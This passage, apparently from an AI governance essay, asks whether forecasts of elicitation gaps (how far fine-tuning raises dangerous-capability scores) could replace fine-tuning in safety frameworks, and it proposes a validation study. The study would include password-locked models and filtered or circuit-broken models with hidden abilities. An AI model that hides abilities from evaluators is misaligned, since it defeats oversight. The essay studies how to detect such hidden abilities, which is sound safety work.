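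Forecasts may be even more useful when a developer claims that a new model is as safe as an older one. Under the code, such a model can be exempt from outside evaluation if its benchmark scores are no higher and the developer knows of no difference that would foreseeably raise the risk. But models with equal scores can have very different elicitation gaps, as the filtered and circuit-broken models did. A higher forecast for the new model than for the older one would be a reason not to grant the exemption.

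For a full evaluation, a developer might argue that the code recognizes more efficient methods with equal or better safety outcomes. The developer would then have to show that forecasts lead to decisions at least as safe as those based on fine-tuning, and nobody has evidence of that.

### Developers' own frameworks and METR's guidance

The major developers' frameworks leave more room for judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Under that policy, a developer could apply the stronger safeguards without fine-tuning the model, because the forecast of 48 has an upper limit of 71 and so doesn't rule out a score above 60. The developer couldn't use the same forecast to justify weaker safeguards.

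Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for evaluations to use suitable surrounding software, computation per answer and "other augmentations". It sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, to warn that a model may reach one before the next full assessment. A forecast could contribute to such an alert. Google DeepMind recognises that others may put far more effort into elicitation than it does, so it evaluates conservatively. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect others to try harder than it does, and may use its own progress as evidence.

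Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no fixed elicitation procedure. An earlier version gave a figure of 1 per cent of compute for elicitation and called for a sixfold buffer. In 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries. It said that specific methods go out of date, and that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. The current policy relies on published arguments about risk. A forecast could form part of such an argument, and outside reviewers might then have to judge the forecast's error record.

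A developer using a probabilistic limit also has to decide what chance of being wrong it will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from other high-risk industries. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without that definition, nobody can say whether a model needs a 95 or a 99 per cent limit. For the forecast of 48 with a typical error of 7 points, that choice determines whether the model passes.

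Guidance from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is closer to a working method. METR (2024) published an example protocol for assessing risks from autonomous systems and suggests that others reuse its elicitation guidelines. Its advice for estimating a model's capabilities when there may be an elicitation gap includes separating spurious failures, such as those a small fix would remove, from real ones. This is an informal forecast, since the evaluator estimates how the model would score if someone fixed those problems. METR warns that wrongly dismissing failures as spurious can lead to an overestimate. In a safety argument, overestimating a model's capabilities is usually better than underestimating them.

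None of these documents appears to allow a forecast to replace fine-tuning as proof that a model is below a threshold. But many developers have reported no fine-tuning. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported for their leading models. Five mentioned no elicitation methods. The only fine-tuning described for the other three was training a version to be helpful without refusing, which Anthropic and OpenAI had done. A mediocre forecast might therefore improve on current practice at many companies, if they used it to choose which models to fine-tune and not to conclude that a model is below a threshold.

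### A study that could validate a score

To find out whether a forecast can do more than set priorities, researchers would have to test it the way developers would use it. They could take about a hundred separately pretrained open models, fit the method and set its limits on the forty oldest by release date, and test it on the sixty newest. The newer group should include models larger than any in the older group, because a random split would hide the problem of forecasting for larger models.

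Each model would face perhaps four types of task, such as security exercises, writing exploits for deliberately flawed programs, harmless laboratory planning and long software projects. The tasks would be graded automatically and have answers that are hard to guess. Each test should have at least 400 items, which would reduce the standard error from chance to about 2.5 percentage points. The researchers would score each model before and after fine-tuning under the same conditions, including the same tools and limits on answer length.

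The budgets need to represent real adversaries. A small budget might be a hundred examples and a weekend on one graphics card, and a medium one several thousand examples and a month of skilled work. The large one could come from the EU code, which for security purposes describes an attacker with roughly ten experienced professionals, several months and up to a million euros. Ten short runs for every model and task would total 4,000 runs and cost about $200,000 at $50 each. Giving every model the large budget on just one task could cost up to 100 million euros. Researchers can therefore validate forecasts for weak adversaries fairly cheaply, but for strong ones they could afford to test only a few models.

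A second team should fine-tune some of the models independently. If two competent teams' results typically differ by 6 points, researchers can't expect a forecast of either team's result to have an error of only 5 points. The study should also include a few models with known hidden abilities, such as password-locked models and a matched pair of filtered and circuit-broken models. The researchers should report results for these models separately, since good results on ordinary models could otherwise hide a complete failure on models with hidden abilities.

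The representation score would have to beat simpler forecasts that use the same information about past models. One such forecast adds the average past gain to the demonstrated score. Others are based on pretraining compute, few-shot accuracy, pass@k or a 100-step training run. The fairest test is probably to combine all the simple measures in one forecast and see how much adding the representation score reduces the error.

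Before fine-tuning any of the newer models, the researchers should publish their forecasts, limits and conditions for success. For a 95 per cent limit on one type of task, they might require that none of the sixty newer models exceeds it. A method whose limits hold exactly 95 per cent of the time would pass this test only about one time in twenty, so they would need to add a margin to their limits. But sixty models without a failure would be good evidence that the true failure rate is below 5 per cent. Testing each model on several tasks wouldn't reduce the number of models needed, because a model that exceeds its forecast on one task may well do so on others. For a 99 per cent limit, they would need about 300 newer models, which may be more than anyone can find.

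The limits must also be close enough to the forecasts to clear some models. The researchers could require an average gap of no more than 12 points, which is the gap needed to clear the model with a forecast of 48. If a method met both conditions, a developer could reasonably skip fine-tuning for models like those in the study, provided the adversaries of concern have budgets the study covered. The developer should still fine-tune a random sample of about one in ten of the models it clears, to find out whether the errors grow as training methods change.
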